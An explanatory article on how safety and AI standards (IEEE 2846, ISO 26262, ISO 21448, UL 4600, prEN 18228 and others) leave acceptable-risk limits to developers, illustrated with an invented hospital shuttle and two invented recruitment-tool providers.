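IEEE 2846, published in 2022, contains a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers "shall" consider. An overview from the working group, IEEE (2022), defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common scenarios, the standard identifies which aspects of other road users' behaviour need a limit. When the vehicle is following another, the limit is on how hard the one in front might brake. When a pedestrian is crossing, the limits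 include walking speed, changes of direction and response time.

The standard specifies which limits a developer must set but not their values. For example, two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the one behind needs half a second to react before it can brake at 6 m/s².

| Assumed hardest braking by the car in front | Gap needed to avoid a collision |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | About 13 m |
| 2 m/s² | Less than half a metre |

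Both assumptions have real sources. According to IEEE, a German regulation uses a maximum braking rate of 10 m/s² for vehicles in front. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes its limits from nearly three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the leading vehicle was 2.0 m/s².

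If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car hits it, the crash counts as a failure of the automated car under the German assumption, because it should have kept a longer gap. Under the Aachen figure, its developer could call the braking unforeseeable. The highest value in a small recording is a poor choice of limit because three hours of ordinary traffic will rarely include an emergency stop.

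A limit can also be too cautious. The working group reviewed research on pedestrians and found average walking speeds of around 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but also one maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter in history. The hospital shuttle would hardly move if it had to allow for every patient on the pavement running that fast.

IEEE 2846 does less than IEEE's overview suggested when it claimed that only this standard "provides a framework for acceptable risk". The IEEE working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, explains that the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It would not apply to a shuttle that failed to detect the pedestrian at all. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no procedure for assessing conformity and doesn't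 specify how the automated vehicle should behave, so two conforming vehicles could still be unsafe together. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that regulators or manufacturers have to choose the values. IEEE has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, with guidance on finding them.

These assumptions are useful for designing a vehicle but a bad basis for deciding which crashes to leave out of its safety record. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers. The driver behind gets the blame each time, but the robotaxis' unexpected braking may well be the cause. Koopman and Widen would require the fleet to do better than human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in its crashes overall.

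### A budget for each class of harm

The methods described so far treat each hazard separately, as the ASIL table does. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposed starting from the total risk instead. This is a research method, not a standard. Several of the researchers worked for companies developing automated driving, and the group intended the method to replace the hazard analyses in both ISO 26262 and the earlier version of ISO 21448.

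The developer first divides harm into classes, such as light injuries, more serious injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. Engineers then sort every conceivable incident into types that do not overlap, such as hitting a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h. Each type gets a frequency limit, which becomes a safety goal. For each class of harm, the contributions from all incident types must add up to no more than the maximum set for that class.

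The table applies this to the shuttle. The numbers are invented and are given per 10 million operating hours. As in an illustration from Warg and colleagues, 70% of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause more serious injuries.

| Incident | Limit | Light injuries | More serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian below 10 km/h | 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian at 10 km/h or more | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
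| Total | | 7.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Budget | | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The shuttle is over its budget for more serious injuries, so this design would be blocked even though it meets the limit for deaths. The engineers could tighten the limit on slow collisions from 10 to 9, which would bring the total for more serious injuries down to 3.9. Or they could reduce the faster collisions, perhaps by lowering the shuttle's top speed.

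The budget can also include events that hurt nobody. In another of the paper's examples, a vehicle comes within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h without touching them. The pedestrian might jump aside or be frightened, and a hospital would want to know how often that happened.

The method handles exposure better than the HARA does, because an automated vehicle partly chooses the situations it gets into. The shuttle can slow down near the entrance or take another road, and the limit stays the same. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) later used such a norm to calculate how reliable a vehicle must be each time it meets a pedestrian. With a limit of 2 faster collisions per 10 million hours, a shuttle that meets one pedestrian a minute could have such a collision in at most 1 of every 300 million encounters. For a motorway vehicle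 that meets one every 1,000 hours, the maximum would be 1 in 5,000.

Warg and colleagues leave the budgets to society, customers and the state of the art. They also admit that stating how many people a vehicle may kill per hour of operation may seem controversial. An explicit number is still better than an implicit one, because outsiders can challenge it. Showing that a vehicle stays within its budgets is the harder problem. Testing against a small budget for deaths takes the same impractical mileage as testing against any other small limit, and the adding-up works only if the engineers have correctly estimated how incidents turn into injuries.

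### When a good average hides a hazard

Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they don't think this is sufficient. A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still pose a hazard that few people would tolerate. In one of their examples, the vehicles halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and the vehicles cause all the rest by rolling through stop signs.

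Risk can also move from one group to another. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses a patent for a car that chooses its position within a lane. When driving between a large truck and a small car, it would keep further from the truck, because a crash with the truck would probably be worse. Total harm would fall, but over millions of miles the drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than the truck drivers. A vehicle that protected its passengers by swerving towards the pavement could also save lives overall while making walking more dangerous.

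The average depends heavily on which roads and vehicles it includes. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a robotaxi that avoids dangerous roads can look five times as safe without driving any better. Similarly, if a robotaxi has automatic emergency braking and the average car doesn't, the robotaxi may look safer even if its automated driver is worse than a person would be in the same vehicle. A fair comparison also needs data that outsiders often lack. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, note that public crash reports in the United States do not include the distance driven.

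Some hazards hardly appear in crash statistics. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* cites 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of them had harmed a person, but a blocked fire engine creates a risk for people far from the robotaxi.

The main reply is that delaying a release also causes deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, which they read as supporting the release of automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. On this view, blocking a vehicle that would save 1,000 car occupants because it would kill 100 more pedestrians would lead to 900 more deaths overall, and the occupants' lives matter as much as the pedestrians'.

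That argument is strong when the only choice is between releasing the vehicle and keeping it off the road, but much weaker when the developer can fix the hazard. A manufacturer can program its cars to stop at stop signs, or keep them away from school buses until the cars can handle them properly, without giving up most of the benefit. Cases where no fix or restriction is available are harder, and in those the 900 lives deserve more weight than Koopman and Widen give them.

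ISO 21448 partly meets the objection. The developer must meet the acceptance criteria and also know of no scenario that could create an "unreasonable risk for specific road users". This requirement would block the school-bus fleet, whatever its average, if somebody had noticed the pattern before release. Warg and colleagues saw the same danger in their own method, and warned that a norm with a low total number of deaths would hardly be acceptable if everyone killed was a child.

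A separate limit for every group would be fairer, but impossible to demonstrate by driving. If the overall limit is one death per 100 million miles and children may account for only a tenth of those deaths, the test grows from 300 million miles to 3 billion. With enough groups, one will also appear worse off by chance. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face more harm, but a regulator that applied this to small enough categories could never approve a vehicle.

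Developers therefore need to assess a car's overall crash rate and its specific hazards separately, with different evidence. Crash data can eventually establish the overall rate. Developers have to test directly how the car responds to school buses, stop signs and emergency vehicles, and a bad result should block the release whatever the overall rate. American regulators already work in roughly this way after release. When Tesla programmed cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, the remedy was a recall for that behaviour, regardless of the cars' overall crash rate.

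## AI standards that leave the limit to the developer

ISO 21448 leaves the limit to the developer, but it covers one kind of product and mostly physical injury. General AI standards apply to anything from a heart monitor to software that sorts job applications, and the harm may be an unfair rejection that nobody notices. The general standards below give the developer a process for deciding how much of that harm is acceptable, but none of them sets the limit itself.

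A recruitment tool might rank applicants for warehouse jobs using their CVs and an online questionnaire, with the employer interviewing the top tenth. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) lists employment decisions among the AI Act's high-risk areas. The company that sells the tool, which the Act calls the provider, will therefore need a risk management system for it.

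### From values to requirements

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for finding out what people value and building it into a system. The project team first describes how the tool will work and whom it will affect. It then asks those people, or others who can speak for them, about benefits and harms from several ethical standpoints. Some questions are about consequences, such as who loses out if every warehouse in a region buys the same tool. Others are about character, such as whether a recruiter who always follows the tool's ranking may stop exercising judgement. The team also asks about duties, such as whether an employer owes every applicant a human reader.

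The answers usually make a long list, which the team groups under a few core values. The team then ranks those values, taking into account the law, the stakeholders' views and the organisation's own principles. IEEE lists common values as guidance but does not rank them, so one team could put fairness first while another puts accuracy first.

Each value kept after the ranking then becomes something an engineer can build and test. The table shows how one value goes through the process, using invented details.

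| Step | Result for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Core value | Fairness |
| What it means here | Someone who took two years off to care for a parent gets the same consideration as anyone else |
| Ethical value requirement | A career break shall not lower an applicant's rank |
| System requirement | The software receives total months of experience, without dates |
| Test | Testers add a two-year break to 500 CVs and change nothing else. No more than 5 CVs may move by more than 10 places |

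The test is necessary because other details in a CV can reveal the break even without dates. The main strength of the method is that if the tool fails, the team can trace the failure back to the person who first complained about career breaks. But IEEE 7000 does not supply the 5 or the 10 in the last row, which sets the limit, so a team could follow the same process and let 50 CVs move by 100 places.

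The ranking can also remove a hazard from consideration before anyone has measured it. If the team puts fairness near the bottom, it may never write a requirement about career breaks that the tool could fail.

Other standards in the IEEE 7000 series make particular properties easier to test. IEEE 7001, on transparency, has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the lowest levels need only documentation or training material. At level 3 the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a different situation. An assessor can test for level 3 by asking the recruitment tool why it ranked an applicant 40th and checking whether it gives an answer.

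IEEE 7001 does not set the level of transparency that a recruitment tool needs. Like IEEE 2846 with its braking assumptions, it identifies the property and leaves others to choose the value. An employer could write "level 3 for users" into a purchase contract, which would give the tool's maker a limit to meet.

IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, has developers record which groups a system may affect, what data it learned from and how they evaluated it. It sets no maximum difference between groups. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design and how to test it, which matters more for a robot than for software that ranks CVs.

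### What the management standards require before release

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, applies to organisations that make or use AI. Each organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI risks against those criteria, and assess how its systems could affect people and society. Designated managers must approve the residual risks.

The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 include a documented deployment plan and a check, before deployment, that the system meets the appropriate requirements. The accompanying guidance mentions release criteria and sign-offs as things a development process should cover. A company that follows all this will have a rule for blocking a release and someone responsible for applying it. But the company writes the rule itself, and its certificate covers the management system. An employer who sees a 42001 certificate therefore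 knows little about how the company's recruitment tool treats women over 50.

ISO/IEC 23894 is weaker still because it contains advice and no requirements, so no hazard can block a release under it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) describes it as guidance on managing AI risk that any organisation can adapt to its own context. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), is identical.

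### The draft European standard

prEN 18228, the standard JTC 21 is writing to support the AI Act's risk management rules, does contain requirements. Under the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), each provider must establish objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft leaves the level itself open. The draft's wording is almost the same as that of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers".

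The scope also excludes managing risks to the organisation itself, which settles one of the objections that JTC 21's experts raised to ISO/IEC 42001.

The draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety by changing the definition of harm. Guide 51 defines harm as injury, or damage to property or the environment. The draft, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, defines it as injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those. Interference with rights is harm even when it causes no loss. If the recruitment tool read an applicant's private messages without consent, the applicant would have suffered harm even if they got the job and never found out.

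The definitions divide rights into absolute ones, which nobody may ever restrict, and qualified ones, such as privacy, which allow interference under conditions set by law. A provider can argue about how much interference with a qualified right is justified. For absolute rights, the draft comes close to setting a limit, because only zero is consistent with the definition, but no provider can prove that a probability is zero. An annex section on setting criteria for interference with rights is informative, not binding, so a provider can decline its advice.

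### Two providers and the same tool

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell identical recruitment tools and both follow the draft. The companies and all the figures are invented.

**Policy and criteria.** Clause 4.2.2 makes management responsible for a policy on how to set the criteria, and clause 4.4 covers the criteria. Both companies decide to compare the share of women who reach an interview with the share of men who do. Alder requires the women's share to be at least 80% of the men's, a rule of thumb that American agencies have used since 1978. Birch allows a gap of up to three percentage points. Under EU equality law, the test is whether a practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify it. The law sets no numerical limit.

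The draft defines acceptable risk, as Guide 51 does, by the current values of society. In practice, Alder and Birch each have to work out what those values are. A note in the draft recommends consultation to bring different views into the criteria, and mentions that advocacy groups and legal representatives could speak for applicants.

To identify risks under clause 6.2, the provider looks at the tool's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could cause harm, then lists the hazards. Both companies list unfair rejection. Alder adds that an employer might use the scores to choose which staff to dismiss. Birch leaves this hazard out because its instructions forbid that use.

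Birch's reason is poor, because the draft counts misuse as reasonably foreseeable when it can result from predictable human behaviour, and a note adds that such misuse may be intentional. This is broader than ISO 21448, which excludes deliberate abuse of a feature. Birch could still maintain that no employer is likely to misuse the system this way, and an informative annex with examples of hazards will not settle the matter. An earlier proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, included plans for checklists of risk sources, harms and countermeasures, though only as an information resource. The May draft has no annex of countermeasures.

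**Estimation.** The draft does not require providers to express severity as a number. Birch rates an unfair rejection as minor because the applicant can apply elsewhere. Alder rates it as serious because many applicants are out of work, and the draft's definition of a vulnerable group can include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood.

Alder has the better case if many employers use the tool, since an applicant rejected by one warehouse will probably do badly at the next. The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), would have helped settle this. Its definition of severity has a note listing what to consider for fundamental rights, including how many people are at risk, whether they include children, and whether the harm can be undone. The May 2026 risk draft defines severity without that list.

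Clause 8 requires a test plan, and clause 7 requires the provider to compare the estimated risk with its own criteria. The AI Act also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, so neither company may see the results first and then choose a measure that suits it. Each tests the tool on past applications from 600 men and 400 women.

| Employer interviews | Men | Women | Alder: ratio of at least 0.80 | Birch: gap of at most 3 points |
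|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top tenth | 11% | 8.5% | 0.77, blocked | 2.5 points, passes |
| Just under half | 50% | 42% | 0.84, passes | 8 points, blocked |

For an employer that interviews the top tenth of applicants, only Alder has a blocking issue. For one that interviews nearly half, only Birch does. Neither company's rule is stricter, and both are objective in the sense that anyone with the data would get the same result.

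They could also disagree about whether the data are evidence of bias. If the tool treated men and women alike, a difference as large as 11% against 8.5% would still occur by chance in about one test in five with 1,000 applicants, but almost never with 10,000. A provider that tests on a small sample and requires statistically significant evidence of bias before blocking a release will therefore rarely block one.

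Even if the tool passed either test, a rejected applicant could still sue the employer for discrimination, and the court would not be bound by Birch's three points.

Germany's electrical engineering association, VDE, lists the risk control measures in EN 18228 in the same order as Guide 51, starting with inherently safe design. Suppose the gap comes mostly from a question about lifting heavy loads. Removing the question is a design change, so it comes first. Then come protective measures, such as having a person review every borderline rejection. A training video for recruiters comes last.

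Alder removes the question. The women's share rises to 9% and the men's falls to 10.7%. The ratio is now 0.84, so the hazard no longer blocks the release. Birch had already passed, but it may still fall short of the AI Act, which requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Removing a question is plainly feasible. Birch might reply that without the question the ranking would be less accurate and the employer would interview more people who cannot do the job.

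Whether that reply counts depends on how far the Act lets providers consider costs. While lawmakers were negotiating the text, some academics argued for a reasonableness standard. Summarizing their case, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that this would let providers consider whether a measure reduces risk enough to justify its cost, and whether it damages the system's overall benefit. The word "technically" in the final text seems to count against Birch. ISO 14971 has a clause on weighing a device's benefits against its residual risks, but the contents list of prEN 18228 has no equivalent.

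After applying the controls, the provider evaluates the risk that remains from each hazard and then the overall residual risk. The overall evaluation has its own criteria under clause 4.4.3 and no equivalent in the ASIL table.

Suppose Birch removes the question too, and both companies get the same results. Women pass under either rule, and so do applicants over 50, 8.8% of whom reach an interview, against 10.4% of younger applicants. But only five of the 100 women over 50 reach an interview. Alder's overall criterion requires each hazard to pass separately, so Alder releases the tool. Birch's criterion covers people who belong to more than one group, so Birch doesn't release it. This time Birch is the more careful company, although five people are too few to prove much and Birch would do well to test on more applications.

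VDE notes that the provider may not place the system on the market if the overall residual risk is not acceptable. The draft standard blocks a release at this step, and the provider makes the decision. A review follows under clause 11, and under clause 12 the provider keeps collecting information after the sale.

Alder and Birch could therefore meet the same requirements and reach opposite decisions about the same tool. Some of their choices, such as Birch's treatment of misuse, can be challenged, but others, including the choice between a ratio and a gap, are legitimate under any reading of the draft's scope.

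### Where the standards and deadlines stand

JTC 21 has finished one standard for the Act, on quality management. Under the October 2025 shortcut, the draft could have skipped a formal vote after a positive enquiry, but members held one anyway, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026 on 30 July. The standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

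Providers can now claim a presumption of conformity for their quality management systems, but this doesn't give them a limit for any particular hazard. In the October 2025 draft, CEN defines quality as compliance with the AI Act and requires the provider to choose how to meet each of the Act's essential requirements. The provider may use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. In one of the draft's examples, a company that makes fall detectors relies on a method it developed in-house. Until the Commission cites a standard on risk management, every provider of a recruitment tool will have to do something similar to set its acceptability criteria.

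That standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. ETUC reported that the working group finalised it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. It went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, nearly 15 months after the planned date listed on iTeh Standards. National bodies collected comments at different times. Greece's consultation ran until 30 June (ELOT, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

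The same iTeh record lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. If the committee meets that date and the Commission takes three months to cite the standard, as it did with EN 18286, providers could rely on the standard from about the end of June 2027. That timeline is optimistic given the delays so far.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to postpone its high-risk rules, and lists the late standards among the reasons. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Even on the optimistic timetable, Alder and Birch would have about five months between the standard's citation and their deadline.

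The amending regulation also describes a grace period for older systems. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a tool before the deadline may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Alder could release its tool in November 2027 with no acceptability criteria. The exemption may not last long for frequently updated software, but it gives companies a reason to release early and then change little.

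### The case for an open limit

The best argument for leaving the limit to the developer is that AI has too many uses for one limit to suit them all. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a rate of missed cases that would be acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. A general standard with a single limit for both would be either too loose for diagnosis or too strict for content moderation.

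The harm also depends on what people do with the output. In another example, software predicts when a machine will fail. The danger depends on whether the maintenance crew acts on the prediction, and whether they have learned to ignore it after false alarms. A committee in Brussels can't set an acceptable error rate for the software without knowing how the crew responds to it.

A fixed limit can also become outdated. Under prEN 18228 the provider takes account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft describes as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. If better tools cut the gap between men and women to half a point, Birch's three points would become hard to defend, even if the standard had not been revised. A limit written into the standard would probably have stayed at three points until the next edition, and companies could have relied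 on it in court.

Medical devices offer a precedent. Manufacturers of pacemakers and insulin pumps have set their own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO 14971 for more than two decades, and regulators in many countries accept the standard. But when CEN and CENELEC published their 2012 edition, they added annexes listing seven points on which it fell short of EU law. One was the manufacturer's discretion over which risks are acceptable. Another was that the standard left room for economic considerations, while the law required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. The current edition, which the Commission cited in 2022, still lets manufacturers set the limit, but their policy has to respect the stricter legal wording. The Commission could treat prEN 18228 the same way.

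### The case against

One objection to this approach is that the company deciding whether 2.5 points is acceptable loses sales if it decides that it isn't. In the car industry, an approval authority often looks at the result. For all but the simplest medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the manufacturer's work before the product goes on sale. The AI Act has no such check for most of the uses in Annex III, so a company that sells a recruitment tool assesses its own conformity and signs its own declaration. The European Union's amending regulation notes that, for Annex III, the codes describing what notified bodies may assess currently concern only biometric systems.

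This weakens the medical precedent considerably. ISO 14971 can leave the limit to the manufacturer partly because someone outside the company can ask why it chose that limit. Authorities can ask Alder the same question, but probably only after its tool has been sorting applicants for some time. People it unfairly rejected will rarely complain, because they can't know how it ranked anyone else.

The open limit is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, which is meant to rule out arbitrary choices. The Commission could decide that "establish objective criteria" is precise enough because it prescribes a process that an auditor can check, as it did for medical devices. Alder and Birch show what the same reasoning would allow in recruitment.

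Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to define the methods and sector standards to set the thresholds, rather than leaving the thresholds to each provider. A standard for clinical software, for example, could require a minimum sensitivity, meaning the share of sick patients it identifies. This is a good solution where somebody is writing the sector's standard. Under the amending regulation, the Commission is to request standards that combine the AI Act with existing product laws, which should help makers of medical devices and lifts. But recruitment software has no product law of its own, and the technical board that oversees JTC 21 has paused new projects outside the Commission's mandate. For the foreseeable future, Alder and Birch will still have to set the thresholds that Bisconti and Galisai would put in a sector standard.

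Lawmakers can set limits themselves. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates. If Alder added a video interview that scored applicants for nervousness, it would be banned whatever acceptability criteria Alder set. The 2026 amendments add a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. This ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

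Even this ban leaves some of the limit open. According to the regulation's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The law names the hazard and makes it block a release, which is much more than prEN 18228 does for any hazard, but somebody still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

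### Fixing the measure but not the number

The two sides of this argument mostly address different questions. A general standard can't state one acceptable error rate for every use, which is a good reason to leave the limit open. But it doesn't follow that each provider should also choose what to measure, how many people to test, and whether to report the results. Those choices produced most of the disagreement between Alder and Birch.

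A standard could settle them without setting a limit. It could require providers of tools that select people to report both the ratio and the gap, for overlapping groups as well as separate ones, on a sample large enough to detect a difference that matters. Bisconti and Galisai propose something close to this for test methods, including reporting confidence intervals and how much results vary between runs. Each provider would still choose its own limit, but an employer could compare the two companies' results.

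Publication would matter as much as measurement. VDE notes that the provider has to describe acceptable residual risks in the instructions for use, so employers should learn something about them. The criteria for judging those risks acceptable belong in the provider's internal records, which applicants don't see. The IEEE 7001 scale seems a better model, because a company that claims level 3 has made a public statement that others can test and compare.

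For new kinds of tool, nobody may know enough to choose a sensible number. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could then require a staged release, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of harm. Alder might start with one employer, which would hold extra interviews with a random sample of the applicants the tool ranked low. If many of them turned out to be good candidates, Alder would have found a problem that its original test could not reveal, because past applications show only how people fared under the old selection method. Applicants in the first stage would still face an unmeasured risk, so a provider should decide in advance what result would make it stop the release.

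## Deciding whether a vehicle may be released

Nobody outside the company has to approve Alder's recruitment tool before it goes on sale. More people can block the hospital shuttle's release, including assessors outside the development team and, in Europe, a government authority.

Suppose the hospital wants the shuttle to run until 11 p.m. The manufacturer's limit is one failure to stop for every 1,000 pedestrians who step in front of the shuttle. Showing with 95% confidence that the shuttle meets this limit takes about 3,000 test approaches without a failure. The shuttle passes in daylight, but in the dark it hits the test dummy in 12 of 3,000 approaches, always when the dummy is wearing dark clothes. These figures are invented, but it is common for a system to be too dangerous even though every part works.

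### Who checks the work under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires independent checks called confirmation measures. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article in a series on electric parking brakes, describes the three types. A confirmation review checks a document, such as the hazard analysis and risk assessment or the safety plan, against the standard's requirements. A functional safety audit checks whether the team followed its planned processes. Only the functional safety assessment checks whether the safety measures are suitable and effective.

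Kugler Maag's *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018* explains when a company needs an assessment. How independent the assessor must be also depends on the highest ASIL in the product.

| Highest ASIL | Assessment before release | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not required | No rule |
| B | Recommended, and a company that skips it must justify this | Anyone except the person who did the work |
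| C | Required | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| D | Required | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and release authority |

The confirmation review of the HARA must have the level of independence required for ASIL D, whatever rating the HARA produces. Otherwise, a team could exempt its own ratings from outside review by rating every event QM.

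*Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares ISO 26262, the car standard, with DO-254, the standard for aircraft electronics. It finds that ISO 26262 calls for independence only for confirmation measures. Engineers can do much of the other checking themselves, so an assessor may be judging test results from the people who designed the part. Partly for this reason, the paper rates ISO 26262 as weaker than DO-254 on verification, though it rates the two as equal on process assurance.

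Even at ASIL D, the assessor can be an employee of the shuttle company. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that the verification standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. An assessor in another department may have a separate manager and budget, but their salary still depends on shuttle sales. The paper also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. Similarly, an assessor who learned the job from the same hazard catalogue as the developers may overlook the same hazards.

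The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Conditional acceptance is for a product whose functional safety is evident despite some open issues, and the report must explain why those issues are tolerable. After a rejection, the developer corrects the problems and the assessor repeats the assessment. A named person at the company, not the assessor, signs the release for production. At ASIL C or D, that person needs a positive assessment to claim conformity.

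According to 42HOW, the company must plan the assessment by the start of system-level development, carry it out progressively and finish it before release. The company might resolve an early objection to the shuttle's scanner by changing a drawing, but the same objection a week before launch could require refitting a fleet.

### The SOTIF release recommendation

The shuttle could pass its functional safety assessment and still hit people in dark coats, because the assessment is about malfunctions and the scanner has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers this hazard. It puts the acceptance criteria in clause 6, testing in clauses 9 to 11 and the release recommendation in clause 12 (ISO, 2022), so the developer sets the criteria before there are any test results to defend.

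ISO notes that one acceptance criterion may need several validation targets. For example, if only 5% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians happened in the dark, the average from these tests would be one miss in 5,000 encounters, well inside the limit. But nurses on the night shift would face one miss in 250. A separate target for darkness would reveal that higher rate.

Under clause 12, the evaluator considers whether the developer completed the analysis, whether the known hazardous scenarios are acceptable, and how strong the evidence about unknown ones is. In practice, the recommendation takes the same three forms as under ISO 26262.

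A conditional acceptance can limit the release to what the tests support, such as daylight service. It can also require missing evidence before launch, such as a new rain test if the recording of the first was lost. It should not rest on a promise to fix a known excessive risk after launch. The night results are above the limit now, and a software update planned for spring would not protect pedestrians before then.

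### The safety case and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the shuttle, the main claim might be that it stops for pedestrians everywhere it operates. The manufacturer would divide this claim by lighting and weather, and give test results for each part. The results for darkness would include 12 collisions, so the manufacturer would have to change either the shuttle or the claim.

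UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, is a standard for judging safety cases for autonomous vehicles. Koopman, the critic of average-based limits, was its lead technical contributor. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard contains hundreds of pages of things to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to pieces of black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road. These "prompt elements" fall under four labels.

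| Label | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address it, with no deviation |
| Required | Address it, unless it cannot apply to this vehicle |
| Highly recommended | Address it, or give a substantial reason for leaving it out |
| Recommended | Consider it; no reason needed for leaving it out |

The developer of a shuttle without radar can thus set aside a required prompt about radar by explaining that the shuttle has none, but the expense of night testing would not justify setting aside a required prompt about darkness. The developer has more room to argue for setting aside a highly recommended prompt, and the assessor has to judge whether the reason is good. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that adding up the vehicle's total risk is only highly recommended, although UL 4600 defines acceptability by total risk.

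The scope of UL 4600, as ANSI reproduces it, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and says design teams are expected to add their own items. UL also states that the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover acceptable risk levels or the ethics of release decisions. The developer defines "safe" in the safety case, so UL 4600 would allow a limit of 1 miss in 100 if the developer could argue for it credibly.

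UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but this person may work for the developer. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team do the substantive technical assessment. An assessor would probably notice if the shuttle's safety case had no evidence about darkness, but would be less likely to notice that the dummy's coat was unusually easy to detect.

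Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside assessor. Companies get no special certificate for conforming, and they don't have to publish the safety case. He told Mobility Engineering Technology that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The hospital should therefore ask for the safety case itself, or at least the part about its own route.

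### What government approval adds

An approval authority can refuse a vehicle even if everyone at the manufacturer is satisfied with it. Highways News described UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, as the first binding international regulation for level 3 vehicles. The regulation sets a fixed limit for a problem very similar to the shuttle's. To be approved, a car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h.

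The new UN rules on automated driving systems, which cover cars, buses and goods vehicles, rely less on such limits. In the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

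That last requirement is open to dispute. Human drivers also hit pedestrians in dark clothes, so the shuttle's maker could claim that 12 misses in 3,000 is no worse than a human driver would do. The authority would have to decide which driver to compare the shuttle with, and whether that driver would have slowed down on an unlit road.

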